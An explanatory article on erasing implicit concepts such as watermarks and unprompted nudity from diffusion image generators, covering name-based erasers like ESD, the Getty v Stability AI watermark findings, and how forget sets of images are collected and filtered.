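# Erasing concepts from image generators when no prompt names them

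## What does it mean to erase a concept that no prompt names?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train such models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models learn much that nobody meant them to learn. In *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave prompts about indoor furniture to Stable Diffusion, a widely used model with public weights. The pictures often had a watermark across them, like those photo agencies use, even though the prompts didn't mention watermarks.

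Liu and colleagues use the term "implicit concept" for content that a model generates even though the prompt does not mention it. They study watermarks, QR codes, stray text and unsafe images. At the least, a user has to discard the image, but such content can also lead to legal trouble. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a report by the law firm CMS on the British lawsuit, the judge found limited trade mark infringement in specific watermarks from early versions of Stable Diffusion.

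A developer could filter the model's output, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the filter off. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of compute and still lets some of the unwanted content through. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that on 4,703 test prompts it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. An eraser needs less compute because it fine-tunes the finished model, training it a little further until it stops producing the target concept.

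In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) count a concept as erased if the edited model, given a prompt that includes the concept, does not return an image typical of it. An implicit concept has no such prompt, so the condition has to hold for every prompt, including the empty prompt and prompts about ordinary subjects such as furniture.

### Unasked and unnamed

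A concept is implicit if it appears in the model's output without being requested. A target is image-defined if someone uses example images instead of a word to tell the eraser what to remove. One can be true without the other in ordinary cases, though the two are easy to confuse.

A watermark is an implicit concept, even though it has an English name. One can describe it to an erasure method with the word or with a set of watermarked images. But the word has almost no effect on whether the model produces one. Across 1,000 samples, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 (p = 0.21) between asking for a watermark and getting one.

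Nudity can be both named and implicit. Users can ask for it by name, and the word "nudity" steers the model, unlike "watermark". But nudity also appears in images generated from prompts that never mention it, which is why *SPEED* (2025), a paper on another eraser, classes it as an implicit concept. The usual test set for unprompted nudity is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the source of the 4,703 prompts above.

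An image generator cannot produce a private person's face from their name, but a user can request the face by supplying a photograph. Arc2Face, a face generator built on Stable Diffusion's design, uses a face-recognition network to reduce the photograph to 512 numbers, which take the place of a word in a fixed template sentence. Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) note in *PIU* that erasers built for prompts do not directly apply, because the user never writes a prompt. The same difficulty arises in *IREU* (2026), which deals with customised portraits made from a photo of the sitter. Such a face is not an implicit concept, since the user asks for it explicitly, but only images, or numbers computed from them, can define it as a target for erasure.

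Some image generators take no text, so a user can't name the concept to erase in a prompt. In *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, Moon, Cho and Kim (2023) wanted to remove features such as a fringe of hair, a beard or glasses from two older families of image generator. They built an interface in which a user looks through generated faces and selects those that show the feature. The selected images define the target, and the rest serve as contrast.

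### How a diffusion model learns and takes direction

Stable Diffusion works on compressed images. An encoder turns an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$, and a decoder turns latents back into images. For each training step, the training program draws random noise $\epsilon$, picks a time step $t$ and mixes the two into a noisy latent $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where the share of noise grows with $t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives $z_t$, the time step and a text condition $c$, and predicts the noise. Training minimises the average squared error:

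$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

To make a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats, often for about 50 steps. The decoder then turns the result into an image. The training loss doesn't distinguish between what a caption mentions and what it omits. If a training photo has a watermark, a good noise prediction has to account for it, even if the caption doesn't mention it.

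The prompt reaches the denoising network through cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, built this mechanism into the network. A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors. In each cross-attention layer, every location in the picture produces a query vector, and every piece of the text produces a key vector and a value vector. The better a query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to that location. The remaining layers process the picture without using the text directly. In an example from Gandikota and colleagues, self-attention, in which parts of the picture exchange information with each other, contributes to a car's features whether or not the prompt contains "car", while the contribution of cross-attention depends on the word.

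The same network can also predict noise with no prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network for both jobs by replacing the condition, at random and with a fixed probability, with an empty placeholder. The result is the unconditional prediction, written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$. During sampling, guidance takes the difference between the two predictions and exaggerates it:

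$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]$$

With a scale $s$ above 1 (7.5 is a common choice) the picture follows the prompt more closely than the plain conditional prediction would.

A negative prompt uses the same formula. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) explains that the standard rule replaces the empty prompt with a description of the unwanted content. When the terms are collected, the prediction for that content has the coefficient $1 - s$, which is −6.5 at a scale of 7.5, so each step moves away from it. The model's weights don't change, and a user can simply leave the negative prompt out. A negative prompt also helps only if the model's prediction for "watermark" is related to watermarks. Liu and colleagues found that a negative prompt did not change how often watermarks appeared in Stable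 Diffusion's output.

### The name-based eraser

Gandikota and colleagues moved this kind of steering from the sampler into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, is the standard point of comparison for later erasers. It starts from a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and from the distribution the edited model ought to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

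An image becomes less probable the more clearly it shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. Bayes' rule turns $P(c \mid x)$ into $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes $P(c)$, which does not depend on the image, and leaves only gradients that the noise predictions already estimate, up to a scaling factor. Out comes the negative-guidance target:

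$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

This target is the unconditional prediction minus $\eta$ times the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, which is the guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$. Fine-tuning then moves the edited model's prediction under $c$, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, towards the target. One thousand updates are enough, and the training requires no collected images.

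ESD uses the concept's name in three places. The model generates the half-finished latents for training under the prompt $c$, the frozen model's conditional prediction inside the brackets uses $c$, and training corrects the model's prediction under $c$. This works for "Van Gogh" because the name reliably produces the style. For "watermark", the generated latents need not contain a watermark, and the difference in the brackets presumably has little to do with watermarks. The target is then mostly the unconditional prediction, which comes from the same weights that produce unprompted watermarks. The loss can therefore reach its minimum without the watermarks being removed. In Liu and colleagues' test, about 11% of images carried a watermark both before and after ESD.

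Name-based erasers can remove some concepts that the prompt only implies. Using the single word "nudity", Gandikota and colleagues cut the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Much depended on which weights they changed. Tuning only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) mainly affects prompts that contain the word, while tuning the other layers (ESD-u) affects the visual concept whatever the prompt. On I2P's sexual-content prompts, classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images as inappropriate; at $\eta = 3$ the figure was 23% with ESD-x and 12% with ESD-u. The method can therefore work on a concept that appears unasked, but it fails when the word chosen for erasure doesn't identify that concept.

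Stronger erasure removes more nudity but also does more harm to other images. With the erasure strength $\eta$ set to 1, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures fell by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, ESD-u removed 92% of nudity cases, and the accuracy fell by 34%.

Other fine-tuning erasers depend on a word, as ESD does. Kim and Qi describe their general form as matching the edited model's prediction under one text embedding to the original model's prediction under another. The dependence remains in newer flow-matching models, which predict a velocity, the direction in which a noisy latent should move, instead of noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss adapted to velocities, with an extra term that suppresses the model's attention to the tokens of the target's name.

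The negative-guidance target needs a condition that singles out the unwanted content, and words are the most convenient condition but not the only one. Gandikota and colleagues tried a variant that erases a single painting, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They made the half-finished latents by adding noise to the painting itself and kept the rest of the algorithm. Cancino Estrada and colleagues went further and replaced the text condition with the numbers that encode a face. They also replaced the unconditional prediction with the prediction for another person, because a face generator without a condition still draws a face with some generic identity, and steering towards it can damage features unrelated to who the person is.

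### The standard measurements

Four numbers recur in the experiments:

- Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the overall statistics of generated images lie from those of a reference set; lower is better.
- The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt according to CLIP, a model trained to relate pictures and text; higher is better.
- The implicit concept ratio (ICR) is the percentage of generated images in which a detector finds the implicit concept.
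- The attack success rate is the percentage of deliberate attempts to bring an erased concept back that succeed.

Each of the four measures misses something, and papers do not always compute or name them the same way. On captions from the same image collection, COCO, Gandikota and colleagues give Stable Diffusion a CLIP score of 0.159, while *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.266, written as 26.6 on a scale multiplied by 100, so comparisons are safe only within one paper. *SPEED* uses "attack success rate" for how often nudity is detected on I2P prompts, but nobody is attacking the model in that test, so its figure is closer to an ICR.

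### Model removal and data removal

Liu and colleagues distinguish two tasks by where the unwanted content comes from. In model removal, the trained model already produces the concept, as Stable Diffusion does with watermarks. The aim is to stop that without changing anything else, so the original model is the standard for what to keep.

In data removal, a user wants to fine-tune a model on their own collection of images, but the collection contains the unwanted concept. Liu and colleagues simulated this with a set of Pokémon cartoons, pasting QR codes onto a quarter of the training images. The user wants the cartoon style but not the codes. The result can't be judged against the original model, because fine-tuning is meant to change it. The right comparison would be a model fine-tuned on a clean version of the collection, but a real user doesn't have a clean version.

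For an experiment with watermarks, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model, called an oracle model, on images that their watermark detector had passed as clean. A detector still found watermarks in about 7% of the model's pictures. Some of those may be false alarms, or the filter may have missed some watermarked training images. But Stable Diffusion already drew watermarks before it was fine-tuned on any user's data, so someone who sets out to do data removal probably has to do model removal as well.

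## Why do models generate watermarks and unsafe content nobody asked for?

Liu and colleagues think the captions are the cause. Many photos on the web have a watermark, but their captions describe the subject, such as a white bathroom, daffodils in a vase, or a fluffy dog. A model trained on such pairs learns to draw watermarks without connecting them to the word "watermark".

A little probability makes this more exact. Write $w$ for the event that an image has a watermark, and $c$ for its caption. Given the prompt $c$, a model that had fitted its training data perfectly would draw a watermark with probability $P(w \mid c)$, the share of training images with that caption that have one. If the word "watermark" is equally common in the captions of marked and unmarked images, adding it to the prompt changes nothing:

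$$P(w \mid c, \text{"watermark"}) = P(w \mid c)$$

So we should expect watermarks to appear even when nobody asks for them, most often for subjects whose training photos tend to have them. Asking for a watermark should have almost no effect.

A network could also reproduce a watermark by memorising a whole watermarked photo. The technical experts in the lawsuit between Getty Images, a photo agency, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, thought this an unlikely source of the Getty watermarks. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) quotes their joint statement. If the mark had appeared on only one photo, repeated many times in the training data, the model would have memorised the whole photo. To learn the mark separately, the model probably needed many different images that carried it, with many different captions, and an agency that stamps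 its logo on millions of photos provides them.

### Putting the explanation to the test

Liu and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture. To test it, they took 160,000 photos from a public web collection, half with watermarks and none with the word "watermark" in the caption, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them using the standard method. The original model produced watermarks in a little over 10% of images. The rate rose during fine-tuning, reaching 30% in the main experiments. Image quality, measured by FID, also improved, so stopping early to avoid watermarks would mean losing some of that improvement.

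Next they kept the number of training photos fixed and varied the share with watermarks from none to all. As that share rose, more watermarks appeared in the output and the FID got worse.

This is good evidence that watermarked training images cause watermarked output. It shows little about the effect of captions, because the experiment changed only the images. A trial of one component of Liu and colleagues' eraser tests the captions better. They added the word "watermark" to the caption of every image in the half-watermarked dataset in which a classifier found one. After fine-tuning on these captions, the model drew watermarks in 17% of images instead of 30%. The photos were the same, so the captions made the difference. But the oracle model, fine-tuned on photos without watermarks, drew them in 7%, so the missing word accounts for only a little over half of the extra watermarks.

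The simple formula also gets the amounts wrong. It predicts that the share of marked images in the output will match the share in the training data, and in Liu and colleagues' three datasets it doesn't:

| Implicit concept | Share of training images | Share of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 50% | 30% |
| Stray text | 100% | 72% |
| QR codes | 25% | 75% |

The QR codes are the odd case, since the model generated them three times as often as they appeared in its training data. It may have overfit, which happens easily with a dataset of only about 800 cartoons.

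### Asking for a watermark

Stable Diffusion behaves much as the explanation predicts. The 11% watermark rate given earlier is for captions from Liu and colleagues' test set. On I2P, 39% of the images were unsafe. The rate ranged from 30% for prompts on sexual content to 51% for prompts on shocking content.

Neither figure is a rate for everyday use. The 11%, like the oracle model's 7%, may include false alarms. Some I2P prompts also come close to asking for unsafe content, so it is only partly true that nobody asked for it. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes its nudity prompts from I2P, and the examples it prints include one that ends in "shocking, sexual" and another that asks for a "sexy belly".

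Liu and colleagues tested whether including the word "watermark" in a prompt affected whether the image had one. Across 1,000 samples, the correlation was −0.08, as noted earlier. For example, a prompt describing a long-haired kitten on a pink blanket ended with "watermark", but the image had none. Another prompt described a man throwing a fishing net and didn't mention a watermark, but the image had one.

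The reported p-value of 0.21 doesn't fit that correlation. With 1,000 samples, a correlation of −0.08 gives a p-value of about 0.01. A p-value of 0.21 would correspond to about 250 samples, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The conclusion holds either way, because the correlation is too small for anyone to use the word to produce watermarked images on demand. If half the prompts had contained the word and 11% of the images had a watermark, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that asking for a watermark made one about five percentage points less likely.

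Liu and colleagues also mapped how strongly cross-attention links the word "watermark" to each location in the picture. If the model connected the word with watermarks, the map would be bright where the mark is. In the example they show, taken from the last transformer layer, it isn't. They report the same failure under three methods for suppressing a concept: a negative prompt; Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers sampling away from unsafe content; and Forget-Me-Not, which erases a concept by lowering the attention scores of its name. One example from one layer is weaker evidence than 1,000 samples, but it supports the same conclusion.

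### Words that do bring up watermarks

Some other words make watermarks much more likely. In September 2022, Stability AI's chief executive received a notice through Hugging Face, a site that hosts model weights. According to the notice, prompts containing "vector art" very often produced images with a repeated watermark from iStock, Getty's stock-image site. A few weeks earlier, a user had posted four pictures on Reddit made from a prompt for vector art of a factory, and one clearly had the iStock watermark. Another user wrote to Getty about a prompt that produced the watermark in well over half of the images. The High Court found that, in Getty's own experiments, "news photo" produced the Getty Images watermark in every model version from 1.2 to 2.1.

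This fits the missing-caption explanation well. Captions of iStock illustrations presumably often contain "vector art" and rarely "watermark", so the model associated the mark with the words that were there. Stability AI's support staff similarly told a user in February 2023 that some words are more likely to produce watermarks because many of the training images paired with them had one.

That month, one of the company's developers wrote in an internal chat that a model trained "w/o watermark conditioning" still produced clearly visible watermarks. The developer found this unsurprising, since half of the data had watermarks. "Watermark conditioning" presumably means giving the network a signal during training that indicates whether an image has a watermark. If so, the company was already considering a way to supply the information that the captions lacked.

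Users disagreed about whether a negative prompt could remove the marks. On Reddit, one wrote that adding "watermark" or "text" usually worked, while another complained of "awful lots of watermarks" even with the word in the negative prompt. A third user, on Hugging Face, still saw a faint Getty stamp after trying "text". Liu and colleagues measured the watermark rate and found no change, which is better evidence than these reports, but they tested only one version of the model and one set of prompts.

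### Why erasing the name fails

According to Liu and colleagues, some name-based erasers need the model to produce the concept on request, so that they can train on pairs of images with and without it. Others need the model to recognise the concept, so that its response to the word picks out the right part of the picture. The correlation experiment is a problem for the first group, and the attention maps are a problem for the second.

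ESD's penalty on an image, $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}$, makes the failure easy to see. Take a clean photo $x_0$ and the same photo with a watermark, $x_1$, and let $c$ be "watermark". After erasure, the odds of getting the marked photo and not the clean one are:

$$\frac{P_\theta(x_1)}{P_\theta(x_0)} = \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x_1)}{P_{\theta^*}(x_0)} \left[\frac{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x_0)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x_1)}\right]^{\eta}$$

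If the training captions were no more likely to contain "watermark" for the marked photo than for the clean one, the bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ doesn't help, because 1 to any power is still 1. For "Van Gogh", the bracket is far below 1 because captions name the painter, so the penalty falls on images in his style.

One could instead erase a phrase that triggers the watermark, such as "vector art". That would probably remove many iStock watermarks, but it would also make the model worse at drawing vector art.

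ESD had some success removing QR codes in the model fine-tuned on cartoons, but it greatly reduced image quality. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because ESD trains the model to move away from the images it used to generate, whether or not they contain the target. Most of this model's images had a QR code, so moving away from them removed many codes along with much that the user wanted to keep.

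### Nudity and its many triggers

Nudity poses a different problem because the word "nudity" does steer the model, but so do many other words, including some that look harmless. Li and colleagues show two prompts in which they say the words "rhodesian" and "birth" triggered nudity, and an automatic nudity detector confirmed this for "rhodesian". They attribute this to a gap between text and images, where a picture can contain things that the meaning of the prompt doesn't suggest.

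Two prompts are too few to show how common this is, and "birth" is the weaker example, since pictures of births often show undressed bodies. But both cases resemble "vector art" in that a word can lead a model to generate whatever often appeared in the images paired with it, even if that has nothing to do with the word's meaning. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work, mention a broader case in which Stable Diffusion is more likely to produce unsafe content when a prompt contains "art" and "women".

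An obvious remedy is to erase more words. Li and colleagues tried this with ESD, first erasing only "nudity", then adding terms such as "porn", "erotic" and "obscene" for a total of ten. They tested each model on ordinary I2P prompts and on versions that an attacker had altered to bring the nudity back.

| Words erased | Ordinary prompts that gave nudity | Attack success rate | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
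|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 76.1% | 17.29 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 11.0% | 58.5% | 17.22 | 0.304 |
| 7 | 4.2% | 38.1% | 17.52 | 0.298 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 29.7% | 17.83 | 0.296 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of extra words soon levels off while image quality gets worse. Their results only partly support this. The last three words made little difference on ordinary prompts, where there was little nudity left to remove, but they cut the success rate of attacks by more than eight points. Image quality did get worse, but only slightly, with FID about 3% worse at ten words than at one.

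A longer list of words helps a good deal with nudity, but three attacks in ten still succeeded with a list of ten words. That is a reason to add example images, as Li and colleagues do. A longer list would probably help much less with watermarks. Synonyms for "nudity" work because people use them in captions, but hardly anyone mentions a watermark when captioning a photo.

### Getty's watermarks in court

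The Getty case shows what this behaviour can mean for a developer. Getty's watermarks contain its trade marks, and it argued that Stability AI infringed them whenever the model drew one. It first had to prove that each version of the model had given at least one user in the United Kingdom such an image, and prompts contrived for the lawsuit did not count unless real users would write similar ones. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith went through the evidence version by version in the High Court:

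| Version of Stable Diffusion | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Proved | Proved |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Proved | Not proved |
| XL and 1.6 | Not proved | Not proved |

For version 2.1, the court had examples from plain prompts, such as "photo of two girls hugging". Another prompt asked for a Japanese temple garden, and the user reported something like the grey Getty stamp on half of the images.

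Nobody established how often this happens. Getty ran prompts copied or adapted from its own captions, which the experts on both sides agreed would probably exaggerate the problem. Stability AI took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection and made 4,000 requests to each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, including 1.4 and 2.1. It found no Getty or iStock watermarks. The experts thought this test probably understated the problem, partly because the collection may lean towards artists' prompts. The result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' 11%, since they counted watermarks of any kind and used captions of web photos.

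In July 2022, shortly before the first release, a prompt engineer at Stability AI gave a rougher estimate, reporting a watermark about once in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. Stability AI had much better data in the more than 243 million stored images that people had made with DreamStudio, its own web service, but Getty decided not to analyse them, apparently because of the cost.

The later versions show how much the training data matters. While Stability AI was developing XL, an employee complained that one early build drew a watermark on every other image, and colleagues discussed whether to delay the launch. The company then worked to remove watermarked images from the training data. After the release, Getty's 2,600 attempts to get watermarks from XL and 1.6 all failed. Separate tests with Getty captions, reworded captions and one prompt that named Getty produced one watermarked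 image from XL and three from 1.6. The judge inferred that the filtering had become good enough to prevent watermarks in normal use.

Filtering the training data doesn't always prevent watermarks, though. Version 1.2 was trained on data that excluded images a classifier rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark, and it still generated watermarks. The models in the case are all from 2022 and 2023, so the judgment can't establish how newer image generators behave.

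Getty won its claims over the iStock marks from versions 1.x, when users accessed the model through Stability AI's own services, and over the Getty Images marks from versions 2.x. The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She rejected Getty's larger claim, that the model itself is an infringing copy of its photos, because the model doesn't store or reproduce them. *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*, from the legal news site Mondaq, reports that this larger claim is the one that went to appeal. *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons in the week of the 2026 hearing, also describes an appeal about copyright, which doesn't cover the watermark findings.

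## How are the images to be forgotten collected?

An eraser that learns from images needs a forget set, the images that show the model what it should no longer produce. Collecting these images is a separate step from training on them. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), a paper on making models forget a whole category of data, chooses the examples first, and any unlearning algorithm can then use them. How hard the images are to collect depends on their content. A model draws nudity when prompted, but someone has to find watermarked images among the model's ordinary output or get them from elsewhere.

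### Looking through random samples

Moon and colleagues built a selection interface that works for features that have no name. To test it, they recruited 13 people from a graduate school to pick out faces with glasses from a set of randomly generated faces. Each person went through 500 faces in about five minutes and got their own edited copy of the generator.

In the other experiments, a classifier sorted the images instead of the user, using 500 generated digits or 5,000 generated faces. The larger number matters because some features are rare. The classifier detected a beard in 22% of the faces StyleGAN generated but a hat in only 2%, so 500 faces would include about 110 with beards and only 10 with hats.

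The classifier may have missed most of the glasses. After the erasure, the participants seem to have counted about 48 pairs in roughly 250 pictures from the original generator, or 19%, while the classifier had detected glasses in 6% of another set. However, the two sets may have differed in other ways.

Selected images can also share features other than the target. In the generator's training photos, people with glasses tended to be older, so the selected faces were probably older than the rest. When the participants compared faces before and after erasure, they found that in 45% of pairs only the glasses had changed. Moon and colleagues attribute the other changes to the link between glasses and age. A user could weaken that link by selecting some young people with glasses, though these may be hard to find.

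Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, measured how long such labelling takes. Their method isn't an eraser, since it leaves the model's weights alone. It trains a small classifier on the labelled images and uses that to steer sampling. But the labelling is the same job:

| Unwanted content | Share of generated images | Examples collected | Time |
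|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 11.9% | 10 | under 2 minutes |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 11.4% | 30 | about 3 minutes |
| Stray text from Stable Diffusion | 23.7% | 100 | at most 5 minutes |
| "Broken" bedrooms | 12.6% | 100 | about 15 minutes |

The bedroom images best justify human selection. "Broken" here means having visual faults that people notice easily but automated tools struggle to detect, so neither a word nor a ready-made detector would have helped. Collecting the 100 examples took about 900 labels.

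Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, also argue for choosing the images from the generator's output. Standard datasets often have no labels for a subtle feature, so a user who wanted outside images might have to build a dataset, whereas the generator can produce as many images as the user is willing to review. They expect users to mark tens or at most a few hundred unwanted images. *FAST* (2023), which filters a generator's output using the same kind of feedback, assumes fewer than 100 because people's time is expensive.

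With a text-to-image model, the choice of prompts also affects which images are collected. The stray text in the table came from a single prompt, "A photo of a human". Ordinary prompts will not produce a private person's face, so someone has to supply photographs of them.

### Filtering with a detector

Selecting images by hand is slow when an eraser needs thousands of examples. To remove watermarks from Stable Diffusion, Liu and colleagues gathered 5,000 prompts that had produced watermarked images. If 11% of images have watermarks and each prompt produces one image, someone would have to check about 45,000 images, which would take seven and a half hours at the pace of Moon and colleagues' participants. For unsafe content, Liu and colleagues generated 47,030 images, ten for each I2P prompt, and had two classifiers label them. They used the labelled images to teach the model a name for the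 content, rather than to train it away from the images directly, but an eraser that trains on the images directly would need to collect them too.

A detector also works for generators that take no prompt. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) studies generators that turn random noise into an image in a single step. To adapt two older erasure methods to them, the researchers generated images, sorted them with a classifier, and kept the noise that had produced images of the target. The same noise produces the same image again, so it can serve as the forget set.

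Detectors make mistakes, and if the content is rare, the mistakes can fill much of the forget set. As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 90% of watermarked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 11% of the model's images have a watermark, someone who wants 200 true examples has to generate about 1,800 images. The detector flags 180 of the 200, but it also flags about 80 of the 1,600 clean images, so only 69% of the forget set is correct. More generally, if a share $b$ of images has the content, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, the correct share of the forget set is:

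$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The same imaginary detector does much better or worse at other rates. The rates below are those that Moon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report, and the last two columns are calculations:

| Content | Share of generated images | Images needed for 200 true examples | Correct share of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hats | 2.1% | 9,500 | 28% |
| Watermarks | 11% | 1,800 | 69% |
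| Beards | 22% | 900 | 84% |
| Unsafe content | 39% | 500 | 92% |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the rates also come from detectors. If 11% is the share of images that the hypothetical detector flags, only about 7% of images actually have a watermark, and 58% of the images in the forget set belong there.

One remedy is to accept only confident detections. When Liu and colleagues picked watermarked photos from a web collection, they required a confidence of 0.9. A strict threshold misses more watermarks, but that matters little when the model can generate more images. A person can also check the images the detector flags. At the pace of Moon and colleagues' participants, checking 260 images would take less than three minutes, so there is little reason to leave the 80 clean ones in.

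### What wrong examples do to training

The damage from mislabelled images depends on how the eraser uses them. If it pushes the model away from each image in the forget set separately, and only 69% of the set is correct, then 31% of the updates push the model away from clean pictures. These updates don't help remove watermarks and may make the model worse at drawing everything else. Missed watermarks also do harm if the unflagged images become the retain set, because the eraser then trains the model to keep producing watermarks. In the example, though, only 20 of about 1,560 unflagged images have a watermark.

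Averaging makes an eraser more forgiving. Moon and colleagues, for instance, find the direction of a feature by subtracting the average latent of the unselected images from that of the selected ones. Write $\mu_w$ for the average latent of watermarked images and $\mu_c$ for that of clean ones. If a share $p$ of the selected images and a share $q$ of the rest have a watermark, and the mislabelled images are otherwise typical, the difference is:

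$$[p\mu_w + (1-p)\mu_c] - [q\mu_w + (1-q)\mu_c] = (p-q)(\mu_w - \mu_c)$$

With $p = 0.69$ and $q = 0.01$, the result points in the right direction but is about a third shorter than it should be. The direction becomes less accurate when the mistakes have something in common. For example, if a detector often takes shop signs for watermarks, the forget set will contain many shop signs, and the direction will partly represent shop signs.

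Few experiments test forget sets that include examples that don't belong. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) studies a different kind of flaw in language models' forget sets, where text is missing, reworded or watermarked. Liu and colleagues came closer by shifting the recorded positions of watermarks in images. Their eraser kept working until the overlap between the original and shifted areas, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to about 0.4. But presumably every image labelled as watermarked still had a watermark. We can therefore only guess how well erasure would work on a diffusion model if three in ten images in the forget set didn't contain the concept.

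### Asking the model for the concept

If the model draws the concept on request, the images can be generated from prompts, without a search. Li and colleagues generated their forget sets from short templates such as "a photo of nudity", "a photo of church" and "a painting drawn by Van Gogh", and used a classifier's scores to discard poor images. Generating an image takes about a second on one consumer graphics card, so 200 images take three or four minutes.

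This method is circular for the content that most needs it. Images are used because the concept's name doesn't work, but this method relies on the name to generate them. It fails outright for watermarks. If adding "watermark" to the prompt makes no difference, 200 images generated that way will contain about 22 watermarks, the same as any other 200. Names can also fail for ordinary objects. Li and colleagues found that "a photo of parachute" hardly ever produced a real parachute, and they had to add phrases such as "in the sky" or "flying".

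This circularity is less of a problem for nudity, because an image can show things that the word leaves out. Li and colleagues tried to show this with nude images that an erasure method had failed to prevent. The CLIP similarity of these images to others generated from "a photo of nudity" was much higher than their similarity to the text "nudity". This is weak evidence, since CLIP similarity tends to be higher between two images than between an image and a text, whatever they show. Li and colleagues' erasure results, described below, are better evidence.

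Prompts that bring up the content without naming it partly avoid this circularity. For example, "vector art" brought up the iStock watermark. Sampling from such prompts raises the base rate, so there are fewer images to look through and fewer false alarms in the forget set. But the examples then all share a subject. An eraser trained on watermarked vector art could reduce its loss by making the model worse at vector art, or it could remove the watermark there and leave it on photographs. Collecting from many different prompts and putting clean vector art in the retain set would help.

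If the content has no name that works in a prompt and no known trigger, the only options are to sample from the generator and select the images that show the content, or to use outside images.

### Real photographs or the model's own images?

Li and colleagues compared the two sources when erasing nudity. They trained their eraser once on self-generated images and once on real ones from a public collection of pornographic and suggestive pictures. The first row is ESD, which uses only the word "nudity":

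| Images used | Ordinary prompts that gave nudity | Attack success rate | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 | 0.302 |
| Real | 14.40% | 33.90% | 23.89 | 0.305 |
| Self-generated | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 | 0.302 |

Using self-generated images instead of real ones halved the success rate of attacks and did much less harm to image quality. The percentages in the last two rows look like counts out of 118 prompts, which would mean about 20 successful attacks instead of 40, a difference that is probably too large to be luck. But real images also helped a great deal against attacks. Most of the improvement over ESD came from using images at all, and a smaller part came from using self-generated ones.

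Li and colleagues' explanation is that self-generated images represent what the model itself has learned about the concept. That makes sense, because an eraser is meant to change what this particular model draws. A real photograph may show something the model would rarely produce, so training on it changes behaviour that didn't need changing. To support the explanation, they plotted both kinds of image with t-SNE, which places similar images close together, and the two groups were distributed differently. But real and generated images differ in many ways unrelated to nudity, such as fine texture, so the plot doesn't show that what the model has learned about nudity differs from what real photographs show.

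Labelling is another possible explanation. The public collection's "sexy" category may include clothed people. If Li and colleagues used it, some of the real images may not have belonged in the forget set, and this alone could weaken the erasure and damage other images. They also filtered the self-generated images for quality and may not have filtered the real ones. The experiment covers one concept and one collection of photographs, so it gives a reason to try self-generated images first but doesn't show that they are better in general.

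### How many images, and which ones?

Li and colleagues tried forget sets of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 images. For nudity, they chose 200 as the best balance between erasing the concept and preserving everything else. They also used 200 for objects such as churches and parachutes, but only 50 for the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso. They didn't test more than 200 images, so a larger set might have worked better for nudity.

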